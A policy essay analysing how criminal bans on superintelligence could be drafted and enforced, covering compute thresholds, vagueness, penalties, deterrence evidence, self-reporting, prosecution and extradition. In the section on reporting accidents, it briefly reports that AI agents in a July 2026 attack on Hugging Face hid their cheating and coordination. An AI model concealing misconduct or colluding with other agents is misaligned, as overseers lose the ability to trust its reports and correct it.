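A ban on creating superintelligence is hardest to apply when the law defines superintelligence by what it could do to the world. A developer can measure how well a model writes code or finds security flaws, but cannot safely test whether the model could overthrow a government. If tests cannot show that a system meets the definition, an honest developer might learn that it has committed a crime only when a court rules that it has, or when the system causes the damage the ban was meant to prevent.

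The same uncertainty helps a dishonest developer. Company lawyers will look for the least restrictive interpretation of a ban. If the law forbids systems that exceed human performance in most domains, they can argue about what a domain is. Medicine could count as one domain, or radiology and surgery could count separately. They can also argue that a model does not have a capability until someone connects it to the tools it needs. A company could keep making such arguments while it trained larger models, and a prosecutor would have to prove it wrong beyond reasonable doubt.

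Regulators in other fields avoid this problem by controlling the dangerous work itself. A government that wants to prevent an epidemic decides which pathogens laboratories may alter, what containment they need and who must approve the experiments, without waiting to see whether an engineered virus can spread between people. A scientist can check each of these requirements before starting. On this view, an AI law should list and forbid the activities that lead to superintelligence.

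Some supporters of a strict ban would answer that careful wording cannot stop companies determined to build superintelligence. Countries have limited the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by controlling the material needed to make them, and much less by defining exactly what a nuclear weapon is. They have used sanctions and sometimes military strikes against governments that tried to produce that material. This describes well how powerful states deal with each other, but a judge in a criminal trial cannot work that way. If the words of the offence do not cover what the defendant did, the judge must acquit, however dangerous the project was. The nuclear example also supports the objection in one respect, because uranium and centrifuges are inputs inspectors can find before anyone has a bomb.

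### Whether earlier markers solve the problem

The drafters can reply to the objection that none of them relies on the outcome alone. A developer who cannot tell whether a model is superintelligent can still tell how much compute it will use and test for precursor skills such as hacking. Because these markers appear before superintelligence does, they solve much of the timing problem, but each has its own weaknesses.

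Compute thresholds miss improvements that need little compute. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering. Four months later, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, released Sky-T1, which it said matched o1-preview on several mathematics and programming tests. The team started from an existing open model and spent about $450 on further training, using eight H100 chips for 19 hours. At full speed, those chips could have performed about 5 × 10^20 operations. That is about 0.5% of the 10^23 limit on post-training in the 2025 draft treaties, and a much smaller fraction of the thresholds in the American bills.

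Sky-T1 was not dangerous, and its makers copied a capability that others had already demonstrated. But a similar discovery could make a much stronger model more dangerous without anyone approaching a threshold. The 2025 treaties would rely on their research restrictions to prevent this, so officials would again have to judge what a line of research was likely to produce.

Thresholds also cover many models that have done no serious harm. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025, just over two years after GPT-4 became the first. The treaties' stricter limit of 10^24 covers still more. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. They describe both as near the frontier at the time of writing, but both would fall below the Sanders–Casar threshold.

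No training threshold can separate dangerous models from harmless ones, because lowering it to catch more dangerous models also covers more harmless ones. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous system, and they would rather set the limit too low than too high. That is reasonable for a rule that requires approval, since a harmless project loses only time and money. It is harder to defend when someone could go to prison for training an ordinary model. A legislature could reduce the unfairness by requiring a licence above the threshold and punishing only those who knowingly fail to apply for one.

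Precursor skills are closer to the danger, but they are hard to separate from useful ones. A model that is better at finding mistakes in software is usually better at exploiting them too. Section 13 of ControlAI's draft therefore requires precautions against abilities that could transfer to a forbidden skill. With that requirement in the law, a company that trained a better programming assistant would struggle to claim that it had not foreseen the improvement in hacking.

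The six traits in the Sanders–Casar bill have a similar problem. Reason reports that they accompany a general definition covering any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. If the six are only examples, a prosecutor could rely on another trait that the developer had no reason to test for. Memory, planning and mathematical ability could all lead to superintelligence. The sponsors should state that only the six traits count, and attach a test and a score to each.

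Published tests would help, though developers could train their models to fail them. Section 13 of ControlAI's draft offers a useful compromise by letting the Home Secretary publish evaluation methods and thresholds, with the results treated as evidence of a material improvement, but not conclusive evidence. A low score would give a developer some assurance, but a prosecutor could still show that the developer had cheated. These provisions should also apply to section 7, where the risk of a long sentence is much greater.

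For systems close to the line, the clearest approach would be for the regulator to send the company an official notice naming the model or activity that worried it. Continuing after the notice would be an offence. ControlAI's emergency directions already work like this. However, a regulator cannot send a notice to a project it does not know about, so hiding a project from the regulator would also need to be an offence. Both offences would depend on facts the managers already know, rather than on a prediction about what their model might be able to do.

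### The legal standard of clarity

In the United States, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process makes a federal criminal law void if it is too vague. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court said that ordinary people must be able to understand what a law forbids, and that the law must not encourage arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), it struck down a sentencing rule for people previously convicted of crimes that posed a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to estimate the risk of an imagined typical crime rather than look at what the defendant had done. A strict requirement about the defendant's state of mind can help save a law. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), which concerned drugs that resemble banned ones, the Court said that requiring proof of the defendant's knowledge reduced concerns about vagueness. A ban on training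 above 10^25 operations would almost certainly be clear enough if the statute explained how to count them. A ban on any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence would be vulnerable if it stood alone. The six listed traits make the Sanders–Casar bill easier to defend, but "greatly accelerate" would still be an obvious subject for a vagueness challenge, and the bill's recklessness standard protects a defendant less than a knowledge standard would.

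British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness, but Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires criminal offences to be clear and foreseeable. If judges cannot read a statute in line with the Convention, the higher courts can declare the two incompatible, which leaves the statute in force but puts pressure on Parliament to change it. In *R v Rimmington* (2005), the House of Lords held that a person must be able to know what conduct is forbidden before engaging in it. In *Cantoni v France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a supermarket manager's conviction for selling products that counted as medicines, even though French courts had disagreed about such products, because as a professional he should have taken legal advice and known that he risked prosecution. Judges would probably expect at least as much care from a large AI company,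 so "material improvement" could well survive, especially if the Home Secretary published tests. The presumption of substantial risk is more vulnerable, because it can depend on a result that legal advice would not have helped the developer predict.

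## How severe the penalties are and whether they would deter

The maximum prison terms in the drafts range from a few months to life, though most drafts set none. Which draft is harshest depends on the offense. The British bill sets the harshest penalty for building superintelligence, but its maximum for ignoring an emergency order to stop is two years. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would punish the same offense with 10 to 25 years, according to Mowshowitz.

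The FRONTIER Act, a newer American bill published in July 2026, would also make it a crime to wilfully defy an order to suspend work on an AI model. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the Secretary of Commerce could issue such an order if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations and posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, which is about 18% of daily revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue.

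| Text | Maximum prison term | Maximum for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK, May 2026 draft) | Life | The greater of £18 million and 10% of worldwide turnover, plus daily fines |
| Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (US model bill) | 10–25 years for felonies; 6 months to 1 year for lesser crimes | Fines, with no amounts in Mowshowitz's account |
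| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US bill) | 20 years | Loss of federal charter and forfeiture; no sum in the sponsors' summary |
| Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Canada, lapsed) | 5 years less a day | The greater of C$25 million and 5% of gross global revenue |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | A crime for wilful breach of an emergency order; no term in the summary | $10 million per violation per day for breaching an emergency order; $1 million for most other breaches |
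| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | None for developers | $1 million per violation per day |
| S. 2938 (Hawley–Blumenthal) | None | No maximum; at least $1 million a day |
| RAISE Act, as amended (New York law) | None | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| SB 53 (California law) | None | $1 million per violation |
| Ball's draft | None | No figure |
| Responsible AI Act of 2025 (US model bill) | None announced | None announced |
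| Treaty drafts by Miotti, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, and Scher and colleagues | None | None |

The gap between a life sentence and a 20-year sentence is smaller than it looks. In England, a judge who passes a life sentence normally sets a minimum term, after which the Parole Board can release the prisoner under supervision. The American federal system has no parole for new crimes, and someone with a 20-year sentence usually serves about 17 years.

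### Canada's lapsed offences

Most of the texts with criminal penalties come from campaigners or individual legislators, so they are a poor guide to what a government would propose. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act is a better guide because it was part of a government bill. According to Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022), ministers introduced the bill in June 2022, and it lapsed in committee when the session ended on 6 January 2025.

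The Act concerned ordinary commercial AI, such as recruitment tools, and would have created three serious crimes:

- possessing or using personal information to build or run an AI system, knowing or believing that someone had obtained it illegally;
- making a system available while knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm to a person or substantial damage to property, or being reckless about this, if it then caused such harm;
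- making a system available in order to defraud the public and cause someone substantial economic loss, if it then caused that loss.

Under Canada's proposed Act, an individual could have been imprisoned for up to five years less a day, according to Shibley Righton's *Canada Proposes Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. The one-day difference matters because the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms guarantees a jury trial when the maximum is five years or more. Companies that broke the Act's everyday rules, such as those on risk assessment, could have been fined up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was greater, but these violations would not have carried a prison sentence.

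Canada's government wanted prison only for misuse of stolen data, fraud, and recklessness that hurt someone. A manager who recklessly released a dangerous model would not have committed the harm offence if the model caused no harm. The Sanders–Casar bill would allow a prison term about four times as long as Canada's, even if no harm occurred. Waiting for harm before punishing anyone makes sense for a faulty recruitment tool, since a court can compensate the people it treated unfairly, but it makes much less sense if the first serious accident could be irreversible.

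### Who would bear the penalty

Executives are the main target of the bills that include prison. The Sanders–Casar bill names company decision-makers, and under section 17 of ControlAI's draft, a judge must consider whether the offender had "executive or senior decision-making authority". That phrase covers directors, people with a significant role in managing the work, and shadow directors, whose instructions a board usually follows. A founder who had left the board but still controlled it could count. (The draft refers to section 250 of the Companies Act 2006 for this, but the definition of a shadow director is in section 251.)

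There are good reasons to focus criminal penalties on executives, who choose the projects, control the money and can see test results from the whole company. A board that fears prison can end a project, while a company whose engineer is imprisoned can hire another and continue.

The greatest legal risk to junior staff would come from their own acts of deception, such as rigging a benchmark (under the 2024 model bill) or deleting required records (under the British draft). An engineer who stays on a project after learning that it is illegal would also be much easier to prosecute in either country.

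The treatment of investors differs more. The Sanders–Casar bill would forbid funding a system with any of its six precursor traits. The British draft has no separate offence of funding, but section 38 lets a court consider funding decisions when deciding whether someone directed or materially influenced the work. A pension fund that owns a few shares would therefore face little risk of liability, while a venture capitalist who made investment conditional on building a banned system would face a high risk.

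Suppliers of computing power could face criminal as well as civil penalties in Britain. Section 22 could make a cloud company's managers guilty of a customer's crime, with the same maximum sentence of life imprisonment, if they knew the customer was building superintelligence and kept renting it chips. Under the 2024 model bill, the owner of a licensed data centre who knowingly broke the conditions of its hardware permit could be guilty of a felony. In New York and California, and under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, only the company would have to pay a penalty.

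### Whether longer sentences deter

A simple model of deterrence multiplies the chance of punishment by its size. If *p* is the probability of conviction and *S* is the sentence, then:

expected sentence = *p* × *S*

Research on ordinary crime suggests that longer sentences mostly do not make up for weak enforcement. They could if people responded only to the expected sentence, which is one year for both a 5% chance of 20 years in prison and a 50% chance of two years.

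The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of the evidence, that the certainty of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment, and that lengthening already long sentences adds little deterrence. David Lee and Justin McCrary used Florida arrest records to test the effect of severity. Offenders there face much harsher punishment once they turn 18, so if severity deterred strongly, offending should drop sharply at that age. Lee and McCrary estimated that the odds of offending fell by about 2%, and their results ruled out a fall of 11% or more.

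Severity sometimes has a larger effect. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied California's "three strikes" law, which threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years to life for another felony. They compared these people with others who had stood trial for two such crimes but had only one conviction that counted. Arrests were 17–20% lower in the group facing the long sentence. A 2006 pardon in Italy released prisoners on the condition that they would serve the rest of their old sentence if they committed another serious crime within five years. Francesco Drago and colleagues found that each extra month of threatened prison reduced the chance of reoffending by about 1.3%. In both cases, people were personally threatened with a specific sentence. An official order to a named company to stop work, with a prison term for defiance, would be closer to this than a general ban.

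A later review by Aaron Chalfin and McCrary, *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), supports Nagin's main conclusion. They found considerable evidence that more police reduce crime, and far less evidence that harsher punishment does. Raising the maximum sentence for building superintelligence from 20 years to life would therefore probably deter few additional people. But the research does not show that adding a prison term would have no deterrent effect where the only penalty had been a fine.

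### What deters companies

In *What Works?* (2016), a meta-analysis of corporate crime, Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues statistically combined the results of 58 studies. They separated the effects of laws, punishments, regulatory measures such as inspections, and combinations of these. Laws alone had little or no effect, and punishments alone had no reliable effect. Only combinations consistently reduced offending. The studies varied a lot in quality, and the results don't show which parts of a combination were responsible. The findings still count against any bill that relies on long prison sentences and does little about inspection.

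Inspections and publicity can both improve workplace safety. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared workplaces that California's safety regulator had chosen at random for inspection with similar workplaces that it had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries by 26% more. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson studied press releases that the federal regulator issued when a penalty passed a set amount. He estimated that the regulator would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance at other workplaces as much as one press release did.

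These findings are hard to apply to frontier AI. The studies measure averages over hundreds of workplaces or thousands of offenders, and a 10% improvement is a success for factory safety. If five companies could build superintelligence and the law stopped four of them, the law would have failed. Researchers also could not reliably measure the effect of a new penalty on so few companies.

The motives are also unusual, since a company's leaders might sincerely believe that a worse rival will build the system if they don't. The British definition covers systems that can overcome the police, and someone who expects to control such a system may not expect to face trial.

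Other differences make deterrence more likely to work. Executives plan years ahead, take legal advice and have a lot to lose, unlike the teenagers in the Florida study. Large data centres are also hard to hide, so violators are more likely to be caught. Deterrence is probably weakest against a small group that needs few chips.

### Whether prison adds something that fines cannot

The person who made the decision often does not pay the fine. The company pays its own fine and may also pay the executive's, though it cannot serve a prison sentence for them. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets a company cover a director's criminal fine if the director acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful.

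The best evidence that executives fear criminal penalties more than fines comes from price-fixing. In 2007, Deloitte surveyed companies and competition lawyers for Britain's Office of Fair Trading. The companies ranked criminal penalties as the strongest deterrent, followed by disqualification from serving as a director, bad publicity, and then fines. Scott Hammond, who then ran criminal enforcement at the US Justice Department's antitrust division, said that his staff had repeatedly found international cartels that stayed out of the United States because their members feared prison there.

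This evidence is useful but limited. The survey measured what companies said, Hammond was describing his own division's success, and neither source covers cartels that nobody discovered. The survey does show that the threat of prison can frighten executives before anyone has served a sentence, because the first British convictions for price-fixing came only in 2008. That gives some reason to think a new AI offence could deter people before any court has tried a case.

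Fear of prison may fade if prosecutions fail. Three businessmen went to prison in the 2008 case over rubber hoses for transferring oil at sea. But the trial of four current and former British Airways executives collapsed in 2010, and prosecutors have won few cases since. An AI law with a life sentence could also lose credibility if the first case collapsed over disagreement about what counts as superintelligence.

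The argument for prison is therefore good, but it supports a moderate term, which a court is likely to impose, more than a very long one, which a court is unlikely to impose. Disqualification also deserves more attention, because it removes an executive from control of the company and, unlike a fine, can't be paid by an employer. British courts can already disqualify a director for up to 15 years after a serious conviction connected with managing a company, so the British bill would not need to create a new power, though American drafters would have to write one.

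### Heavy sentences and the reporting of accidents

Very long prison sentences could make AI more dangerous if they led developers to hide their mistakes. Governments need to know quickly when a model has escaped a test or learned a forbidden skill, and they may only find out if the developer tells them. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Engineers with access to a company's internal logs will often know about such behaviour before any inspector does.

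Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed the choice between reporting and silence in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). In their model, someone who stays silent faces the expected sentence, *p* × *S*. Someone who reports faces a known penalty, *R*. It pays to report if:

*R* < *p* × *S*

Suppose a manager sees a 10% chance that investigators will discover the problem and that she will then go to prison for 20 years. Her expected sentence if she stays silent is two years. She is much better off staying silent if reporting would bring the full 20 years, but better off reporting if it would bring a fine or one year. A longer sentence for people who stay silent strengthens the reason to report if people who come forward get a much lower penalty. The objection is therefore strongest against a bill that gives both groups the same penalty.

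The British draft punishes hiding records too lightly. The maximum sentence is two years, while the crime those records might prove carries a life sentence. A guilty developer could rationally destroy the evidence and risk two more years. Parliament should raise the penalty for concealing evidence of a superintelligence project and reduce the penalty for people who report one.

Aviation offers some evidence that people report more mistakes when they are protected from punishment. In 2001, Denmark passed a law that protected air traffic controllers from punishment if they reported their mistakes promptly. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who worked for the Danish air traffic service, wrote in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003) that reports of aircraft flying too close together then rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. However, this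 was one small service with no comparison group, and the law also made it an offence not to report, so immunity may not explain the whole increase.

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found a similar combination in an American programme that reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own environmental violations. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if the law gave them immunity from prosecution, and if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. Immunity helps most when people think they might otherwise get caught.

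If an AI law protects offenders who report themselves, the difficult question is which of them should qualify. The American system for pilots protects them from fines and suspensions if they send a confidential report to NASA within ten days, but it excludes deliberate violations, crimes and accidents. Copying those exceptions would leave out the cases that matter most under the AI bills, because the misconduct would usually be a crime and might already have caused an accident. An exception for reckless conduct would be almost as damaging, because a developer could not know whether a prosecutor would later call her reckless, and her lawyer would probably tell her to say nothing.

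A better rule would give immunity to anyone who promptly reports the dangerous work, stops it and preserves the evidence, unless they set out to build a forbidden system. People who did set out to build one could receive a shorter sentence for helping to stop it. Competition authorities go further and offer full immunity to the first cartel member to confess, so each member has reason to fear that another will confess first. The same fear could lead someone to report a secret AI project with dozens of staff, but it would have little effect on a group of three committed friends.

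In the United States, some protection may be legally necessary. The Fifth Amendment lets individuals refuse to incriminate themselves, and in *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not punish a gambler for failing to register when registering would have helped to convict him. An engineer could make a similar argument against a duty to report her own crime. Congress could address this by barring prosecutors from using the report, or anything they learned from it, against her. Companies have no such privilege, so Congress could require them to report without that protection.

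Protection from prosecution would not help an employee who fears losing her job. California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for critical safety risks against retaliation and requires the largest developers to set up an internal reporting process, according to Mondaq's *California enacts SB 53 setting new standards for frontier AI safety disclosures*. The Center for AI Policy also listed whistleblower protection among the main provisions of its 2024 bill. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident in confidence, but *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, points out that it dropped the employment protections in the June draft. The critique recommends restoring them, which would be an easy way to raise the chance of catching a violator.

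## Who would prosecute, and across which borders

The drafts contain many rules on detecting breaches but very few on prosecuting them, so each country's ordinary investigators and prosecutors would handle most cases.

| Draft | Who detects a breach | Who investigates | Who brings charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty | National governments | National authorities | National prosecutors, if national law creates a crime |
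| Treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | States and an international agency | National authorities, with international inspectors | National prosecutors, if national law creates a crime |
| Scher and colleagues | Intelligence and police agencies; inspectors | National authorities, with coalition inspectors | National prosecutors, if national law creates a crime |
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | The new federal agency | The agency; the FBI under the general rule | The Justice Department under the general rule |
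| Center for AI Policy, 2025 | Private auditors and the new federal office | The federal office | No new crimes announced |
| ControlAI | Suppliers of computing power; Home Office inspectors | Inspectors and police | Nobody named, so the ordinary prosecutors |
| Sanders–Casar bill | The Department of Artificial Intelligence | The department; the FBI under the general rule | Nobody named in the sponsors' release, so the Justice Department |

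### How an American regulator refers a case

Federal regulators can often impose civil penalties themselves, but only the Justice Department can normally bring a federal criminal charge. A regulator that suspects a crime refers the case:

1. The regulator's staff send their evidence to a US attorney, the chief federal prosecutor for a district, or to a specialist division in Washington.
2. Prosecutors decide whether to take the case. They can decline it, and no court will normally order them to change their minds.
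3. If they take it, the FBI can apply for search warrants, and a grand jury, a panel of 16 to 23 citizens, can order people to testify or hand over documents.
4. At least 12 grand jurors must agree to a felony charge, unless the defendant waives this right.

Prosecutors do not have to wait for a referral. An engineer could go straight to the FBI.

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would give its agency useful evidence, such as permit applications and monthly test results, but the Justice Department would keep the power to bring charges unless Congress expressly moved it. The 2025 announcement mentions no new crimes, so referrals under that bill would probably rest on existing ones, such as lying to a federal agency.

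The Sanders–Casar bill would require companies to submit plans to the new department before they develop advanced AI, according to Roll Call. The department would therefore know about companies that follow the rules, but would need other ways to find those that don't. The sponsors' release in Orlando Advocate says the department would be responsible for "enforcing a prohibition on artificial superintelligence" but does not mention prosecutors. The Atomic Energy Act is clearer, because Section 221 requires the FBI to investigate suspected crimes under the Act and allows only the Attorney General to prosecute them. Sanders and Casar, who compare their maximum sentence to nuclear law, could usefully copy this section too.

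Leaving charges to the Justice Department gives the president a lot of influence over whether the law has any effect. In February 2025, President Trump ordered a pause in new investigations under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which makes it a crime to bribe foreign officials. Two months later, prosecutors dropped a case against two former executives of the technology company Cognizant. A president who wanted American companies to build superintelligence could treat an AI law the same way. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal charge, so a later president could revive the cases unless the earlier one had pardoned the executives.

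If the Justice Department did not bring charges, nobody outside the government could do so or force it to. The Supreme Court said in *Linda R. S. v. Richard D.* (1973) that a private citizen has no legally recognised interest in whether the state prosecutes someone else. The 2024 model bill lets a second official challenge an agency head who is too lax, but winning that challenge would not oblige the Justice Department to charge anyone.

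### Detection and prosecution in the United Kingdom

ControlAI's May 2026 draft relies heavily on companies that supply computing power. The Home Secretary would designate the largest suppliers, which would have to regularly report their total capacity and which customers have the largest shares of it.

The inspection rules do not fully cover these duties. Section 25 allows routine inspections of designated suppliers to check a list of duties, but the list omits the duty to report suspicious customers, the only one that applies to small suppliers. Inspectors therefore could not enter a small data centre to check whether it had failed to report such a customer unless they had grounds to suspect one of the main offences. They also cannot enter homes, so the police would need a warrant to search an engineer's home for a laptop.

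Section 31 lets the Home Secretary hand enforcement functions to another public authority, possibly the National Crime Agency. Those functions include inspections and notices but not bringing criminal charges. The United Kingdom has three prosecuting authorities, and which of them took a case would normally depend on where the crime was committed.

| Part of the UK | Prosecuting authority | Head | Private prosecutions |
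|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Crown Prosecution Service | Director of Public Prosecutions | Allowed, unless a statute requires consent |
| Scotland | Crown Office and Procurator Fiscal Service | Lord Advocate | Extremely rare; a serious case needs the High Court's permission |
| Northern Ireland | Public Prosecution Service | Director of Public Prosecutions for Northern Ireland | Allowed, but the Director can take over |

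In England and Wales, the Crown Prosecution Service considers whether there is a realistic prospect of conviction and whether a prosecution is in the public interest. In Scotland, the procurator fiscal, a local public prosecutor, can direct the police investigation. Scots law also requires more than one source of evidence for the essential facts, a rule known as corroboration. An engineer's testimony about a secret project in Edinburgh would not be enough by itself, but training logs could support it. A company with offices in London and Edinburgh might face either system, and the two prosecution services would have to agree on which went first.

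Cases against the government would be harder. The main offences expressly bind the Crown, but Part 4, which contains the inspectors' powers and the penalties, does not. In *R (Black) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2017), the Supreme Court held that the workplace smoking ban did not cover state prisons because Parliament had not made clear that it bound the Crown. A military laboratory could use the same argument to turn inspectors away. Adding a sentence to Part 4 saying that it binds the Crown would fix this.

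### Private prosecutions

The May 2026 draft does not require the consent of the Attorney General or the Director of Public Prosecutions to start a prosecution. Most serious crimes in England and Wales, including murder, don't need such consent, but some offences similar to this one do. The Biological Weapons Act and the Chemical Weapons Act, which also carry life sentences, both require the Attorney General's consent for prosecutions there.

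Unless Parliament required consent for prosecutions, anyone could ask a magistrates' court in England or Wales to summon the head of an AI company. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and campaigners who believe its work endangers everyone might well try. In a similar case in 2019, Marcus Ball, who had raised money from the public, obtained a summons against Boris Johnson over his claims about the cost of EU membership, but the High Court quashed it. A company could also use a prosecution to embarrass a competitor.

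The Director of Public Prosecutions can take over private prosecutions and stop them. In *R (Gujra) v Crown Prosecution Service* (2012), the Supreme Court upheld a policy of stopping them unless a conviction was more likely than not. Private prosecutors would lack the inspectors' powers, so they would rely on leaks and published test results. Few such cases would reach a jury, but a summons for a crime punishable by life imprisonment could still damage a company and its staff.

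One argument for leaving private prosecutions open is that the Attorney General is a member of the government, which might protect its own research or a company it had persuaded to invest in Britain. Requiring the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions would be a sensible compromise, since the Director decides individual cases independently of ministers.

### What international bodies could do to individuals

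None of the three draft treaties gives an international body or court the power to try or punish a person. Inspectors under the MIRI agreement could refuse to approve a company's training run, and Miotti's treaty would have governments report suspects to the UN Security Council. But any criminal trial would take place in a national court. Formal disputes under the 2025 drafts are between states.

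In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest extending the law on crimes against humanity to AI researchers, but this would change the situation only in part. The United States and China have not joined the International Criminal Court, so even after an amendment the Court could not normally try an American for building superintelligence in California or a Chinese citizen for building it in Shenzhen. The Security Council can refer cases involving non-members, but either country could veto a referral.

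Evidence would also be a problem in a national trial under a treaty. Scher and colleagues want intelligence and police agencies to find hidden chips by combining supply-chain records, electricity use, mandatory reports, whistleblower accounts and state intelligence. This is a good way to find a data centre, but agencies may refuse to reveal their methods in court. British law also generally forbids using intercepted communications as evidence. Inspectors would therefore need to collect separate evidence that prosecutors could show to a jury, such as the chips and training logs.

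### A training run approved in London

Suppose the directors of a British company meet in London and approve a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations. They intend the model to do AI research by itself. The run takes place in a data centre in Canada, where local staff do all the technical work. No Canadian offence covers the project, because Canada's AI bill lapsed in 2025.

Whether the directors could be prosecuted under ControlAI's draft depends on section 38, whose subsections support different answers. Section 38(4) favours the directors because it says nobody commits an offence solely through activities "carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom". Section 38(2) covers people who direct or materially influence activities, but only activities in the United Kingdom. The list in section 38(5) includes approval and funding decisions, but a court may use it only to decide whether someone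 directed the work, not where the work took place.

Section 38(3) helps the prosecution. Work counts as taking place in Britain if a substantial share of the steps behind it happens there. Organisational steps, such as approving a budget or setting a project's goals, count as well as technical ones. If London staff also designed the model, the prosecution would have a strong case. If the directors only signed a plan written in Canada, a court might decide that their part was too small.

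The prosecution could also avoid the argument about the run by charging the directors over the meeting, which took place entirely in London. Section 7 forbids activities designed to "facilitate the development" of superintelligence. The directors would reply that section 1 describes the Act's purpose as preventing development within the United Kingdom, and that prosecuting them over the meeting would make section 38(4) almost useless for any project with a British board.

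In *R v Sheppard* (2010), two men wrote racist material in England and published it on a server in California. The Court of Appeal upheld their convictions because a substantial measure of what they did took place in England. Judges could take the same approach to section 38, but because people could face life imprisonment under it, the bill itself should state whether approving a foreign project from Britain is an offence.

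Other British law would not cover this case. People in England can be guilty of conspiring to commit a crime abroad, but generally only if the act is also a crime in the country where they plan to do it. The directors could also avoid the draft bill by meeting in Toronto and leaving the whole project to the Canadian office. The Chemical Weapons Act avoids this problem by applying to British nationals and companies anywhere in the world. If the AI bill is meant to stop British companies from building superintelligence, it should do the same.

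The Sanders–Casar bill would probably not cover these directors, at least until they released the model in the United States without approval. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, as the Supreme Court explained in *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016). If the directors met in San Francisco instead, prosecutors could argue that they were developing the system there. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that the bill applies abroad, as section 832 of the federal criminal code does for its offence on foreign nuclear weapons programmes. The sponsors' press release relies instead on agreements with other countries, cooperation with allies and export controls. Controls on American chips might stop the Canadian training run sooner than a criminal charge would.

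The run is twenty times the limit in all three treaties. If Canada had joined one of them, it would have to stop the run, but the directors would face prison only if Canadian or British law provided for it. If Canada had not joined, the response under Scher and colleagues' agreement would begin with ordinary pressure such as sanctions and visa bans. A visa ban on the directors would be one of the agreement's few measures that affected them personally.

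### Extradition

Extradition is the legal process by which one country hands a suspect to another for trial. Most extradition treaties require dual criminality, meaning the conduct must be a crime in both countries. Under the treaty between the United Kingdom and the United States, the conduct must also be punishable in both by at least a year in prison. Judges look at what the suspect did, so the offence can have a different name in each country.

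Extradition can fail for a new crime if the conduct was not also criminal in the other country, as the case of Ian Norris shows. American prosecutors accused Norris, a former head of the British company Morgan Crucible, of fixing prices. In 2008, the House of Lords refused to extradite him on that charge because price-fixing by itself had not been a crime in Britain at the time. He could still be extradited for obstructing the investigation, which was a crime in both countries, and an American jury convicted him of conspiring to obstruct it. An AI executive might likewise avoid extradition for building a forbidden system but still face it for ordering staff to destroy the evidence.

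If only the American bill became law, British courts would probably refuse to extradite a London executive for breaking it. If both bills became law, extradition would still be uncertain for some offences. For example, training a large but harmless model could break the American pause but would not be a crime in Britain. Extradition would be much more likely if the model could automate AI research, because both bills cover that work.

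A British judge can also block extradition if much of the suspect's conduct took place in Britain and a trial abroad would not serve the interests of justice. In 2018 the High Court relied on this rule, and on concerns about Lauri Love's health, to stop his extradition to the United States, where prosecutors accused him of hacking government computers from his home in England. An executive who had approved everything from London would raise the same rule in court.

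Prosecutors would be unable to get custody of some suspects. The United States has no extradition treaty with China or the United Arab Emirates, and Chinese law forbids the extradition of Chinese citizens. A treaty on AI could help by defining a common offence and requiring each state either to extradite a suspect or to send the case to its own prosecutors. The UN Convention against Torture contains this duty. In 2012, the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, held that Senegal had breached it by failing to prosecute Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad. A special court in Senegal convicted him four years later. A dispute between governments can therefore lead to an individual's trial, but only if the treaty contains such a duty.

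Investigators may need foreign evidence even when the suspect is in their own country. An agreement in force since 2022 lets British authorities request data directly from American technology companies, but only for crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Under the British draft, this would cover developing superintelligence but not hiding records or disobeying an emergency direction, which carry a maximum of two years. For these lesser offences, investigators would have to ask the American government for help, which is slower.

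### Whether national crimes move the work abroad

Opponents argue that a national ban would only move AI development to other countries. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a compulsory U.S. pause without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. His point about self-regulation is fair, but it leaves open how an American prosecutor would stop a project in another country.

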